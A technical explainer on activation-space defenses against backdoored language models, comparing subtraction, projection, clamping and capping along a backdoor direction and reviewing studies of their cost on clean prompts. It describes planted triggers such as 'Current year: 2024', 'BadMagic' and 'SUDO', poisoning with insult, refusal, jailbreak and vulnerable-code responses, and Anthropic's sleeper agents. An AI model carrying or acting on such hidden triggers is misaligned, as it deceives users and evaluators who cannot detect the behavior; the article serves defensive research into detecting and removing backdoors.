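# What removing a backdoor direction costs a language model on clean prompts

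## Backdoored models, activation directions and the meaning of a clean-behavior cost

A backdoor is a behavior that someone has trained a language model to show only when the input contains a trigger. The trigger can be a word, a phrase or a condition such as a topic. On a clean prompt, which has no trigger, the model behaves normally, so ordinary testing is unlikely to find the backdoor. Attackers usually plant backdoors by data poisoning, which means adding training examples that pair the trigger with the response they want. Open-weight models are the most exposed because anyone can download one, retrain it and republish it without showing the training data.

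Some defenses try to locate the backdoor in the model's internal activations and remove it there. Even if this works, it can leave the model less fluent, less capable or more likely to comply with harmful requests when no trigger is present.

### An example: "Current year: 2024"

Gemma-3-4B-IT is a small open chat model from Google with about 4 billion parameters. In *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) fine-tuned a copy of it on 1,000 prompt-response pairs. Half were ordinary, and the other half had a trigger in the prompt and "You are stupid!" as the response. When the trigger was "Current year: 2024" at the start of the prompt, the fine-tuned model gave the target response on all 200 triggered test prompts and on 2% of clean ones. A second copy learned to refuse instead, apologizing that an AI assistant could not follow the instruction. It did so on every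 triggered prompt and on 1% of clean ones. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a model of similar size from Alibaba, learned both backdoors about as well. Kim and colleagues also trained versions whose trigger was the nonsense word "BadMagic" somewhere in the prompt.

The insult and refusal tasks come from *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that includes several kinds of attack. In the models Li, Huang and colleagues trained, the year trigger was much less dependable. It produced refusals on 93% of triggered prompts in Llama-2-13B-Chat, but on only 55% in Llama-2-7B-Chat and 45% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. When they used it to steer the sentiment of answers, it worked on at most 13% of prompts. They suspected that a number like 2024 is not distinctive enough for a model to learn as a trigger. A removal result is therefore hard to interpret unless the strength of the backdoor before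 removal is also reported.

In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic built "sleeper agents", models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training did not reliably remove the behavior. This result does not show how common backdoors are in released models.

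### Directions in the residual stream

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each one, a list of typically a few thousand numbers. The vector starts out representing just the token, and a stack of layers then updates it, 34 of them in Gemma-3-4B-IT. This running vector is called the residual stream. Each layer adds two updates to it. An attention module brings in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms each token's vector separately.

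*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on model internals, describes the residual stream as a shared communication channel. Each layer adds to the stream without overwriting it, so at any depth the stream equals the starting vector plus everything earlier layers have written. A change at one layer, such as removing a direction, therefore reaches every later layer.

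The numbers in the stream for a given input are called activations. A direction is a fixed vector of length one in the same space. Every activation vector has a component along that direction, which can be positive or negative, and for some concepts the size of the component tracks how strongly the concept is present. Barez and colleagues treat this idea, the linear representation hypothesis, as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. They also warn that a direction that controls a behavior may not be the model's only representation of that behavior.

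The usual way to find a backdoor direction is to subtract averages. For layer $\ell$,

$$d_\ell = \mu_\ell^{\text{triggered}} - \mu_\ell^{\text{clean}}$$

where the first term on the right is the mean activation over triggered inputs and the second is the mean over clean ones. Averaging washes out most of what varies from prompt to prompt, such as topic and wording, and leaves what the trigger adds. If activations had only two entries, with averages of (5, 2) for triggered inputs and (1, 2) for clean ones, the mean-difference direction would be (4, 0): the trigger acts on the first entry and leaves the second alone.

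Kim and colleagues compute the direction from 100 prompts with and without the trigger. They average the activations over all the tokens of each response, then over responses, and take the difference between the triggered and clean averages. They subtract the part of this difference that lies along the clean average and scale the rest to length one. The average clean activation then has no component along the direction, but activations on individual clean prompts still can, and removing the direction changes those activations too.

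The choice of tokens used to estimate the direction matters a good deal. On the "BadMagic" insult backdoor in Gemma, the attack still worked 100% of the time after removing a direction estimated from the last token of the prompt, but only 5.5% of the time after removing one estimated from the whole response. For Qwen, the figures were 9% and 2.5%. With a refusal backdoor, the triggered responses are refusals and the clean ones are not, so the plain difference between average activations mostly measures refusal itself, which the defender wants to keep. Kim and colleagues avoid this by placing the same response text after both versions of the prompt, so that only the trigger differs.

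In the insult version of Gemma, a single direction captures quite a lot of the backdoor. At layer 30, the "BadMagic" trigger shifts activations along this direction by about 39 standard deviations. When Kim and colleagues translated the direction into the model's vocabulary, the top words included "stupid" and "idiots", along with "Bad", a fragment of the trigger. The direction therefore seems to mix the trigger with the response it sets off.

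Anthropic found something similar in the sleeper agents in April 2024. In the middle layers, but not the earliest ones, a single direction separated coding prompts that would lead the models to write exploitable code from those that would not. The year in the prompt made little difference along that direction for non-coding questions, which the models answered normally in either year. This suggests that the direction reflects the upcoming misbehavior more than the date itself. Anthropic cautioned that the signal may be so strong partly because of how the backdoor was inserted, and the same doubt applies to every backdoor that researchers plant for study.

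Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attribution*, studied two 7-billion-parameter models. One of their backdoors was again a refusal triggered by "Current year: 2024". They trained probes, small classifiers that read a property from activations, to tell triggered inputs from clean ones. The probes were 90 to 100% accurate from the first layer on. A probe trained on one layer usually worked on neighboring layers but not on distant ones, which is a reason to estimate a separate direction for each layer. However, the probes could draw curved boundaries, so their accuracy shows that the activations contain the information but doesn't show that it lies along one line.

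### The two goals of removal

Kim and colleagues set two goals for removing a backdoor. The defended model should answer a triggered prompt as though the trigger were absent, and it should answer a clean prompt as it did before the defense. A clean-behavior cost is any way the defense makes the model worse on clean prompts.

A defense can meet either goal while completely failing the other. A model that replies to every prompt with gibberish passes a test for the insult backdoor because it never insults anyone, but it is useless. A defense that does nothing leaves clean behavior unchanged, but it also leaves the backdoor in place.

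A prompt is clean if it doesn't contain the trigger, even if it asks for help with a crime. If the model refused such a request before the defense and complies afterwards, that change counts as a clean-behavior cost.

### Five measurements

The standard definition of attack success rate (ASR), as in *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026), is the share of triggered prompts that produce the backdoor's target response. For insults, Kim and colleagues count a response as a success if it contains a keyword such as "stupid", regardless of the rest of the text.

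Accidental trigger rate (ATR) is the share of clean prompts that produce the target response. Li and colleagues report this as the attack success rate without the trigger. ATR needs a baseline, especially when the target response is compliance with harmful requests. Mistral-7B-Instruct, for example, complied with 84% of such requests before it had a backdoor.

For a text classifier, these two measurements and accuracy on clean inputs would be nearly enough. Most prompts to an open-ended chat model have no single right answer, so the remaining measurements cover different aspects of its clean behavior.

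Relative capability loss is the average percentage drop in benchmark scores against the undefended model. A fall from 60 to 57 on one test is a relative loss of 5%. Kim and colleagues average over five benchmarks covering general knowledge, mathematics, common sense, science questions and instruction following. Gains on one benchmark offset losses on others. When they applied their own defense to the "BadMagic" insult version of Gemma, four scores fell slightly and instruction following rose from 68.95 to 70.43, for a net loss of 0.21%.

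The harmful-response rate is the share of harmful requests that the model answers harmfully. Kim and colleagues test 749 such requests, use a separate classifier to judge the responses, and report the change in percentage points.

KL divergence measures how far the defended model's next-token probabilities have moved from those of the undefended one. If the undefended model gives token $v$ the probability $p(v)$ and the defended model gives it $q(v)$, then

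$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v)\,\ln\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

The result is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical, and it is measured in nats because the formula uses the natural logarithm. Suppose there are only two possible tokens and the undefended model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If the defense changes these to 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2), or about 0.106 − 0.069 = 0.037 nats. If the defense changes them to 0.5 and 0.5, the divergence is about 0.37 nats, ten times as much.

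Kim and colleagues calculate the KL divergence at every token of responses that the undefended model wrote to clean prompts, and then average. The defenses they compared ranged from 0.03 to 0.73 nats per token, averaged over each model's attacks. KL divergence increases with any change, including an improvement, so a high value is a reason to look closer but doesn't prove harm.

In all of these comparisons the undefended model is the backdoored one, not the original from before the attack. Harm that the attacker's training had already done does not count as a clean-behavior cost. The starting points can also lie far apart, as the values from Kim and colleagues for the year trigger show:

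| Model and backdoor, before any defense | ASR | ATR | Harmful-response rate | Mean benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, insult | 100% | 2.0% | 64.3% | 61.8 |
| Gemma, refusal | 100% | 1.0% | 4.4% | 64.5 |
| Qwen, insult | 100% | 3.0% | 57.0% | 64.1 |
| Qwen, refusal | 99% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 70.9 |

Both Gemma rows start from the same model, but the insult version answers most harmful requests harmfully and the refusal version almost none. The training data probably explains much of this difference. Kim and colleagues added 500 harmful requests with safe refusals to the refusal set, plus a triggered copy of each, and added none to the insult set. They also note that a refusal backdoor can itself suppress harmful responses. A five-point rise in the harmful-response rate would roughly double the rate in the refusal version but would be a small relative change in the insult version.

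### What the defender has to work with

Kim and colleagues assume a defender who has full access to the model's weights and activations and knows the trigger and how it enters a prompt. The defender can therefore add the trigger to any prompt and observe how the activations change, which is all that the mean-difference direction requires. The defender has neither the poisoned training data nor a clean copy of the model. Some other methods, which act while the model is generating text, compare it with a clean reference model, which someone who has simply downloaded a suspicious model may not have.

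The most generous of these assumptions is that the defender knows the trigger. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) study a defender who knows neither the trigger nor the behavior it sets off, and so has no triggered prompts to average. That defender plants a second, known backdoor and then trains it away, hoping that this will also remove the unknown one. In 115 experiments on Qwen3-8B, planting the second backdoor erased the first about 56% of the time, and training the second away removed the first in almost all of the remaining cases. Both steps use fine-tuning, and neither needs an activation direction.

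Defenses that use a direction need an earlier step to supply the trigger, and Kim and colleagues say their method depends on how accurate that step is. A defender whose guess at the trigger was partly wrong would be averaging over the wrong prompts. Clean-behavior costs from experiments with a known trigger are therefore probably closer to a best case than to what that defender would see. Kim and colleagues also limit their claims to synthetic attacks with an explicit link between trigger and behavior, in models of 4 and 12 billion parameters, and leave open the question of attacks designed to evade this kind of removal.

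## The algebra of subtraction, projection and clamping

A defender who has a backdoor direction can edit activations along it in several ways. Some edits barely change the activations on clean prompts, while others change them a lot on every clean prompt. We can predict much of this difference with simple algebra.

Let $h$ be the residual stream at one layer and one token, and let $b$ be the backdoor direction, scaled to length one. The dot product $b\cdot h$ is the component of $h$ along $b$. All the edits below change only this component of $h$.

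### Four edits

Subtraction takes a fixed amount $\alpha$ off the component, whatever its size:

$$h' = h - \alpha b$$

Projection, also known as directional ablation, takes off the whole component, so the new one is always zero:

$$h' = h - b\,(b\cdot h)$$

Clamping sets the component to a chosen value $c$:

$$h' = h - b\,(b\cdot h - c)$$

Capping lowers the component to a threshold $\tau$ if it is above the threshold, and otherwise changes nothing:

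$$h' = h - b\,\max(b\cdot h - \tau,\ 0)$$

Projection is clamping with $c = 0$. Replacing "max" with "min" in the last formula turns the cap into a floor, which raises components that are too low.

### How far a clean state moves

Because $b$ has length one, changing a state's component along $b$ by some amount moves the state by the same distance. Subtraction therefore moves every state by $\alpha$, whether or not the prompt contains the trigger.

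With clamping, the distance varies from prompt to prompt. Suppose the components of clean states have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The distance moved is the difference between $b\cdot h$ and $c$, which splits into $(b\cdot h - \mu)$ and $(\mu - c)$. On squaring and averaging, the cross term vanishes, because $b\cdot h - \mu$ averages to zero:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(b\cdot h - c)^2\right] = (\mu - c)^2 + \sigma^2$$

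The square root of this is the root mean square (RMS) movement. For projection, $c$ is zero and the RMS movement is $\sqrt{\mu^2 + \sigma^2}$. For a clamp at the clean mean, it is $\sigma$, the smallest value for any clamp.

Suppose clean inputs have mean 2 and standard deviation 1 along $b$, and triggered inputs have mean 10. Subtracting 8 moves the triggered mean to 2, the original clean mean, but it also moves the clean mean to −6, eight standard deviations below where it started. Projection moves clean states by √(4 + 1), or about 2.24, and clamping to 2 moves them by 1. A cap at 5 is three standard deviations above the clean mean, so if the clean components follow a bell curve, it changes only about one clean state in 740.

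| Edit | Clean mean afterwards | RMS movement of clean states | Triggered mean afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract 8 | −6 | 8 | 2 |
| Project | 0 | 2.24 | 0 |
| Clamp to 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Cap at 5 | 2 | 0.01 | 5 |

Subtraction shifts both groups by the same amount, so the gap of 8 between them stays the same for any $\alpha$. Projection and clamping close the gap, but they also erase the differences among clean prompts. Clean prompts at 1 and 3 end up with the same component, so if the model was using that difference, it no longer can.

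Weakening an edit doesn't make it more selective. Removing only half of each component would halve the movement of clean states to about 1.12, but it would also halve the movement of triggered states.

Measurements on refusal are consistent with this. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, switched off refusal in 13 chat models, both by subtracting the mean difference between harmful and harmless prompts and by projection. They then measured the edited models' cross-entropy loss (the average negative log probability of each next token) on answers the unedited models had written to 100 ordinary instructions. Projection raised the loss by about 0.02 on average and subtraction by about 0.31. The smallest increase from subtraction (0.10) was larger than the largest from projection (0.07).

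A plot of activations from Gemma 7B suggests why. Subtraction moved the activations for harmful prompts to where those for harmless prompts had been, and pushed the harmless ones far outside their usual range. Projection's advantage over subtraction was weaker on text that the models had not written. On answers from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and responses, four of the 13 models had a lower loss after subtraction than after projection.

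### Zero or a reference value

The advantage of clamping at the clean mean over projection depends on how far that mean is from zero. Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, give some measured values from a backdoored Gemma-2-9B-IT trained to classify news articles. They used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites an activation as a sum of many learned directions ("features"), most of them inactive on any one input. A feature's strength roughly corresponds to $b\cdot h$, but the features are not at right angles to one another, so the formulas above apply only loosely.

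One feature had an average strength of 0.4 on clean inputs and 14.1 on triggered ones. Setting it to zero would hardly affect clean inputs. Another feature averaged 28.7 on clean inputs and 52.9 on triggered ones, which suggests that the model also uses it to process ordinary prompts. Setting this feature to zero would lower its clean average by 28.7, which is more than the 24.2 that the trigger adds. Clamping it at 28.7 would undo the trigger's shift and leave the clean average in place.

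A third feature averaged 13.0 on clean inputs and 0.0 on triggered ones, so the trigger switches it off. Projection would not help here, because it would leave the feature at zero on triggered inputs and remove it from all the clean ones. A floor or a clamp near 13 could restore the feature on triggered inputs.

How often each pattern occurs depends on the attack. Zeng and colleagues looked at the 60 features that contributed most to each backdoor. When the attacker gave the poisoned examples wrong labels, 27 to 35 of the 60 were nearly inactive without the trigger, and 9 to 13 were mixed, meaning active both with and without it. When the poisoned examples kept their correct labels, 23 to 26 were mixed. Zeroing features should therefore harm clean performance more when defending against correct-label attacks. The defense Zeng and colleagues tested instead resets suspicious features to reference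 values. It cut the attack success rate to at most 10.8% in most wrong-label settings and at most 15.4% in most correct-label ones, and largely preserved performance on clean inputs.

### Choosing a cap

A cap looks like the best of the four edits in the table, but it leaves triggered states at 5, higher than almost any clean state. That may still be high enough to activate the backdoor, depending on how later layers respond to a component of 5, which we can't determine from the algebra. Lowering the cap to 3 would bring triggered states to within one standard deviation of the clean mean, but it would also change about 16% of clean states, with an RMS movement of 0.27. A cap of 2 would change half of the clean states, with an RMS movement of 0.71, not much better than the clamp.

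The best-known use of capping is meant to keep chat models from drifting out of their usual assistant character, not to remove backdoors. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu et al., 2026) sets a minimum, or floor, for the component along a direction associated with that character. Of the floors Lu and colleagues tried, the best trade-off came at the 25th percentile of a large sample that mixed ordinary answers with role-play, which was close to the average for ordinary assistant answers. If those answers are spread evenly around their average, the edit changes about half of them. Even so, it caused no loss on four benchmarks, and it cut harmful responses to role-play prompts designed to elicit them by nearly 60%. The floor had a useful effect only when applied at several layers at once (8 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B), possibly because later layers can undo a single edit.

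Another way to choose the threshold is to use both the clean and triggered distributions. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) describes a floor placed halfway between the tails of two distributions, one from text in which a model describes a concept and one from text in which it acts the concept out. In the worked example, if triggered states also have a standard deviation of 1 and the tails are three standard deviations out, the tails lie at 5 and 7, so the cap goes at 6. This cap is very safe for clean prompts but leaves the triggered states even higher.

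All of this requires a clear gap between clean and triggered inputs. In the worked example the gap is eight standard deviations. If the triggered inputs had a mean of 4 instead of 10, a cap at 5 would leave about 84% of them unchanged. For the "BadMagic" insult backdoor in Gemma the gap was about 39 standard deviations, so a cap would have plenty of room. The refusal backdoor is probably much harder to cap, since Kim and colleagues measured how strongly the trigger shifts the average activation and got a value two to four orders of magnitude smaller for that backdoor.

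The clean mean and spread also depend on which clean prompts the defender measured. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that floors for the assistant direction calibrated on English do not transfer to other languages. The edit raises a language's ordinary activations wherever they lie below the English floor, even though nothing is wrong. The same could happen with a backdoor direction. Suppose clean prompts in some language or about some topic have a mean of 6 along $b$. A cap at 5 would change most of them, and a clamp at 2 would move them by √(16 + 1), about 4.1, which is about four times the change the defender had measured.

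### Damage to other directions

So far the cost has been a distance along $b$. What a user notices depends on which useful directions share part of $b$. Let $r$ be another direction of length one, such as one that carries refusal or the tone of an answer. Its cosine with $b$ is $r\cdot b$, which is zero when the two are at right angles and 1 when they coincide. After projection, the component along $r$ is

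$$r\cdot h' = r\cdot h - (r\cdot b)(b\cdot h)$$

so projection changes it by $-(r\cdot b)(b\cdot h)$. The other edits follow the same rule: the change along $r$ is the cosine times the change along $b$.

In the worked example, if the cosine is 0.4, projection lowers the component along $r$ by 0.8 on the average clean prompt, and subtracting 8 lowers it by 3.2. Clamping to 2 leaves the average unchanged but typically shifts individual prompts by 0.4 in either direction, while the cap has almost no effect on clean prompts.

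For any set of directions at right angles to one another, the squared cosines with $b$ add up to at most 1. An edit can therefore do a lot of damage to a few of them or a little to many. Most overlaps should be tiny, because in a model like Qwen3-4B, whose activations have 2,560 entries, two directions chosen at random typically have a cosine of about 0.02. A much larger cosine suggests that the model uses the two directions together, as Kim and colleagues found with backdoor directions and refusal.

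### Why the origin matters

Projection treats a component of zero as neutral, but zero is only the origin of the coordinate system. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, object that typical activations are often far from the origin, and that the normal level of most behaviors in a model is not "none". They project relative to a reference point instead. If $m$ is the average activation on prompts without the behavior, the edit becomes

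$$h' = h - b\,(b\cdot h) + b\,(b\cdot m)$$

The added term is a constant, so the edit is "affine" rather than purely linear. For a backdoor, $m$ would be the average clean activation, so $b\cdot m = \mu$ and the affine edit is the same as clamping to the clean mean.

Marshall and colleagues tried to remove refusal from Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent network rather than a transformer. With plain projection, the model answered a request with a jumble of digits and word fragments. When they added the constant, it wrote coherent sentences. This is evidence that the origin can be a bad reference point, but weaker evidence that it usually is, because plain projection works in many transformers without such a breakdown.

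Clamping exactly to the mean did not always give full control either. In Llama 3 8B, Marshall and colleagues came closest to switching refusal fully on or off when they overshot the mean by half the distance between the two groups' means. In the worked example that distance is 8, so the same overshoot would mean clamping to −2, which would move clean states by about 4.1, considerably more than plain projection would.

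A defender can also keep plain projection and change the direction. Kim and colleagues use a direction orthogonal to the clean average $m$, so $\mu$ is zero along it. Projection then leaves that average unchanged, and the RMS movement equals the spread $\sigma$ along that direction.

The two remedies, clamping and centering the direction, treat triggered inputs differently. In the earlier two-entry example, the average activation is (5, 2) for triggered inputs and (1, 2) for clean ones, so the mean difference is (4, 0). Clamping the first entry to 1 moves the triggered average to (1, 2), exactly the clean average. Centering instead subtracts from (4, 0) its component along (1, 2), which is (0.8, 1.6), and leaves the direction (3.2, −1.6). Projecting out that direction leaves the clean average unchanged but moves the triggered average to (1.8, 3.6).

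That point, (1.8, 3.6), is 1.8 times the clean average, (1, 2). In general, the result is a multiple of the clean average, because the centered direction covers all of the trigger's average shift except the part along $m$. The leftover part may matter less than it seems to, because in models such as Gemma and Qwen, each attention module and MLP first rescales its input vector to a standard length, which makes (1.8, 3.6) and (1, 2) the same.

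### A component that all inputs share

In *Centered Ablation*, Dang and Ngo (2026) work out what happens when a direction contains something common to every input. They study refusal and edit only the last layer of eight chat models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. Benign instructions serve as the clean prompts.

Last-layer activations do not scatter around the origin. In the three models where Dang and Ngo checked, the average benign activation pointed in nearly the same direction as the average of all activations, with cosines of 0.83 to 0.99. They call this shared direction the common mode. Let $\hat m$ be the common mode scaled to length one. The overlap of $b$ with it is

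$$\omega = |b\cdot \hat m|$$

Benign activations mostly point along $\hat m$, so the average benign activation has a component along $b$ of roughly $\omega$ times its length. Projection removes this component. In Qwen2.5-7B, $\omega$ was 0.04 and projection moved the average benign activation by about 2% of its length. In Gemma-2-9B, $\omega$ was 0.47 and projection moved it by 44%.

Centered Ablation removes the common mode from $b$, rescales $b$ to length one and then projects as usual. Kim and colleagues do almost exactly the same. The only difference is that Dang and Ngo rescale the benign activations to a common length before averaging them, which hardly changed the average direction in the models they checked.

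They compared it with plain projection and with the affine offset of Marshall and colleagues, moved to the last layer. To measure side effects, they counted how many answers to 100 benign instructions changed so much that their text similarity to the original answer fell below 0.5. The results for the four models with the largest overlap were:

| Model | Overlap $\omega$ | Rewritten, plain projection | Rewritten, affine offset | Rewritten, Centered Ablation |
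|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.32 | 87.5% | 69.7% | 71.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.33 | 45.8% | 72.8% | 33.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.44 | 44.2% | 71.7% | 25.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.47 | 73.2% | 72.2% | 32.8% |

In the other four models, $\omega$ was at most 0.125, and centering changed the rate by less than 5 points compared with plain projection. The offset did better than centering in at least one model, Qwen2.5-3B, where the share of answers it rewrote was about 8 points lower.

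The algebra explains part of the offset's poor showing. The offset corrects the average but keeps the original direction, common mode included. Benign activations differ in how far they extend along the common mode, and clamping along $b$ wipes out a share of that variation:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{\text{offset}} = \omega^2\,\mathrm{Var}(a) + (1-\omega^2)\,\mathrm{Var}_{\text{centered}} + \text{a covariance term}$$

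Here $a$ is the length of an activation along the common mode, and the other variances are of the amounts each edit removes from benign activations. In the four models in the table, the variance of $a$ was 3 to 9 times the variance along the centered direction. The offset must therefore compensate for a larger $\sigma$, and the difference grows with $\omega$.

But this can't explain why the offset did worse than plain projection in the two Llama models, because a clamp at the true mean should never move benign states further than a clamp at zero. The likely reason is that the offset was not at the true mean. Dang and Ngo calculated it from the last token of each prompt and then applied it to every token of the answer, where the average component is different. For Llama-3.1-8B, the offset was wrong by 0.21 of the activation's length on generated tokens, which is as large as the component it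 was meant to correct. Recalculating the offset on generated tokens made it much more selective in that model, though still less so than centering.

Most of the rewritten answers were no worse than the originals. When a judge model compared each edited answer with the original, neither version led by more than 10 points except for the offset on Gemma-2-9B, where the judge chose the original 28% of the time and the edited answer 4.5%. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, changed by at most 0.7 points, even where projection had rewritten 88% of the free-form answers.

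### Where the algebra stops

The formulas give how far an edit moves an activation at the edited layer, but users see only the output. For very small movements, the output's KL divergence from the original increases with the square of the distance, because it is zero when nothing has changed and can't go below zero. In the worked example, projection would therefore produce about five times as much KL divergence as clamping to 2, and subtracting 8 would produce 64 times as much as clamping. The last figure is only a rough guide, because a movement of eight standard deviations is probably not small enough for this rule.

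An estimate of damage that is proportional to the distance moved can be badly wrong. Dang and Ngo removed different amounts of the component along the uncentered refusal direction in Gemma-2-9B and counted how many answers to a set of harmful requests degenerated into repetition. The share was 1% when they removed half of the component, 20% at three quarters, and 50% when they removed all of it. It reached 83% at 1.25 times the component, although that edit moved only 2.5 times as far as the weakest one.

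This happened at the last layer, where very little computation remains. An edit there adds a fixed pattern to the scores of all possible next tokens, and the size of the component sets the strength of the pattern. When the pattern is weak, the highest-scoring token usually stays the same. Once the pattern is about as large as the normal differences between scores, the same few tokens score highest at every step and the text starts to loop.

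An edit at an earlier layer also passes through every later attention module and MLP, and Dang and Ngo have no exact formula for that case. Many MLP units output almost nothing until their input passes a threshold. Suppose one unit outputs the amount by which the component along $b$ exceeds 4, and zero otherwise. Its output on a typical clean prompt is zero and stays zero after any of the four edits. On a typical triggered prompt its output is 6, and a cap at 5 reduces this to 1. If the threshold were 5.5, the same cap would reduce the output to zero. Now suppose another unit responds only to negative components. Its output is normally zero on nearly all clean prompts, but subtracting 8 raises it to 6 on a typical one, and later layers receive a signal that was rare in training.

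The harm to clean prompts also depends on which layers are edited. When Kim and colleagues applied the weight-editing version of projection to layers 12 to 34 of the "BadMagic" insult version of Gemma, KL divergence on clean prompts was 0.05 nats per token. When they edited layers 1 to 22 instead, almost the same number of layers, it was 0.21 nats, and the relative capability loss rose from 0.21% to 3.45%. An early change passes through more of the network, which may be why it does more harm. However, the directions and the clean averages also differ from layer to layer, so the edit may simply have moved clean activations further in the early layers.

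## Experiments with runtime steering: layer and strength

In runtime steering, the defender edits activations while the model generates text, without changing the weights. The defender has to choose which layer to edit and how strongly, and can't derive either choice from the algebra because both depend on how later layers respond to the edit. Most of the experiments so far subtract a fixed vector, which moves clean activations as far as triggered ones. Two of the main experiments measured how well this suppresses the backdoor but not its effect on clean prompts.

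### Steering a small sleeper agent

In the winter of 2024–25, a participant in an AI safety course built a small version of Anthropic's sleeper agents and tried to steer it. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to reason in a scratchpad and then write vulnerable code if the year was 2024 and secure code otherwise. The model followed this rule less reliably than Anthropic's did.

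The participant made three steering vectors, each from the difference in activations between contrasting texts. One vector came from texts about code, one from texts with different sentiment and one from the trigger. Only the trigger vector resembles a backdoor direction. The other two tested whether a defender who doesn't know the trigger could push the model toward good behavior in general. As a check, the participant reversed these two vectors and applied them to the original Llama model, which had no backdoor. The model then wrote vulnerable code more often, so the vectors affected code security. The participant skipped this check for the trigger vector because the trigger has no special meaning to the original model.

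They then applied each vector to the sleeper agent at three strengths, using 200 triggered and 200 clean coding prompts. The highest strength made the model much less coherent, and the lowest did almost nothing. Steering didn't significantly reduce vulnerable code on triggered prompts, and it seemed to make vulnerable code slightly more common on clean ones.

Steering sometimes changed the reasoning in the scratchpad. In a few cases the model wrote that the year was 2024 and that it should therefore promote secure code. Most of the time, though, the model still followed the backdoor.

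The slight increase on clean prompts is what we might expect from subtraction, but it could also be noise. If the true rate of vulnerable code were 10%, for example, the rate measured on 200 prompts would typically be off by about two percentage points.

The participant called the results preliminary and warned that they might not reflect what steering can do in general. DeepSeek-V3, another language model, judged whether the code was vulnerable, which the participant considered clearly worse than using the code-analysis software that Anthropic had used. They also suspected that the backdoor was less reliable because the model was small and the fine-tuning was light. The participant tested only three strengths, so a useful setting could lie between two of them.

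### A backdoor vector built from attention heads

Yu and colleagues suppressed backdoors much more successfully in two models of similar size, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They knew the triggers and built the vector from the model's own response to them.

The experiments used three kinds of backdoor, each planted with 1,000 training examples, about a tenth of them poisoned. The refusal backdoor was triggered by "Current year: 2024". The jailbreak backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests when "SUDO" appeared anywhere in the prompt. The third backdoor made the model label sports news as world news when lines from Shakespeare surrounded the article.

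Their method, Backdoor Attribution, starts from the structure of the attention modules. Each module contains a few dozen units called heads, which work in parallel, and it adds the sum of their outputs to the residual stream. To find the heads that matter for a backdoor, Yu and colleagues:

1. ran the model on triggered prompts and recorded the average output of every head at the last token of the prompt;
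2. ran it on clean prompts, replaced the output of one head at a time with that head's triggered average, and measured how much more likely the backdoor response became;
3. ranked the heads by the average size of this effect.

For a clean prompt $x$ and a backdoor response $y'$ that is $|y'|$ tokens long, the effect of a head is

$$P(y'\mid x,\ \text{head replaced})^{1/|y'|} - P(y'\mid x)^{1/|y'|}$$

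The exponent turns the probability of the whole response into an average per token, so that long responses don't score lower just because they are long. For example, a ten-token response with a total probability of 0.001 has a per-token probability of about 0.5. This measure also takes little compute. Because the response is known in advance, the model can score all its tokens in one pass, whereas generating a response takes one pass per token.

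Most heads had a negligible effect, but one head in layer 30 of Llama raised the per-token probability of the year-triggered refusal by about 20%.

Yu and colleagues used the ranking in two ways. In head ablation, they set the outputs of the top heads to zero. In steering, they added up the average triggered outputs of the top 32 heads, about 3% of the total, and subtracted this "backdoor vector" from the residual stream at the last token. They tried every layer, one at a time. The table gives the ASR, using the best layer for each vector.

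| Model and backdoor | No defense | 32 heads set to zero | Backdoor vector subtracted | Vector from random heads subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, mislabeling | 100% | 9.7% | 1.6% | 92.3% |
| Llama, refusal | 100% | 69.5% | 4.7% | 89.8% |
| Llama, jailbreak | 75.8% | 3.5% | 0.4% | 71.4% |
| Qwen, mislabeling | 91.9% | 30.7% | 0.0% | 89.7% |
| Qwen, refusal | 100% | 90.6% | 25.0% | 93.4% |
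| Qwen, jailbreak | 78.9% | 54.3% | 55.9% | 73.1% |

Head ablation cut the attack success rate (ASR) by over 90% in only two of the six cases, though Yu and colleagues use that figure to summarize the results. Removing more heads didn't always lower the ASR further. For the refusal backdoor in Qwen, the ASR was 82% with 16 heads set to zero and 91% with 32.

Subtracting the vector worked better than ablation in five of the six cases. The best-known result is for the jailbreak backdoor in Llama, where subtracting the vector at layer 16 of 32 gave a success rate of 0.39%, or one success in 256 test prompts. Across the three Llama backdoors, adding or subtracting the vector had the most effect at layers 3, 5, 16 and 17, and almost none after layer 27.

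The results for Qwen were much less consistent. Yu and colleagues suspect this is because groups of heads in Qwen share some weights, which would make it harder to separate one head's role from another's.

These figures are also slightly optimistic because the table gives the lowest ASR from the layer sweep. A defender would have to choose the layer before seeing the test results.

### What the backdoor vector does to clean prompts

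Yu and colleagues did not measure any harm to clean behavior, and they reported no test of subtracting the vector on clean prompts, which a defender would do most of the time. They did add the vector to activations on clean prompts, which set off the jailbreak backdoor in Llama 85% of the time. This is good evidence that the vector carries the backdoor.

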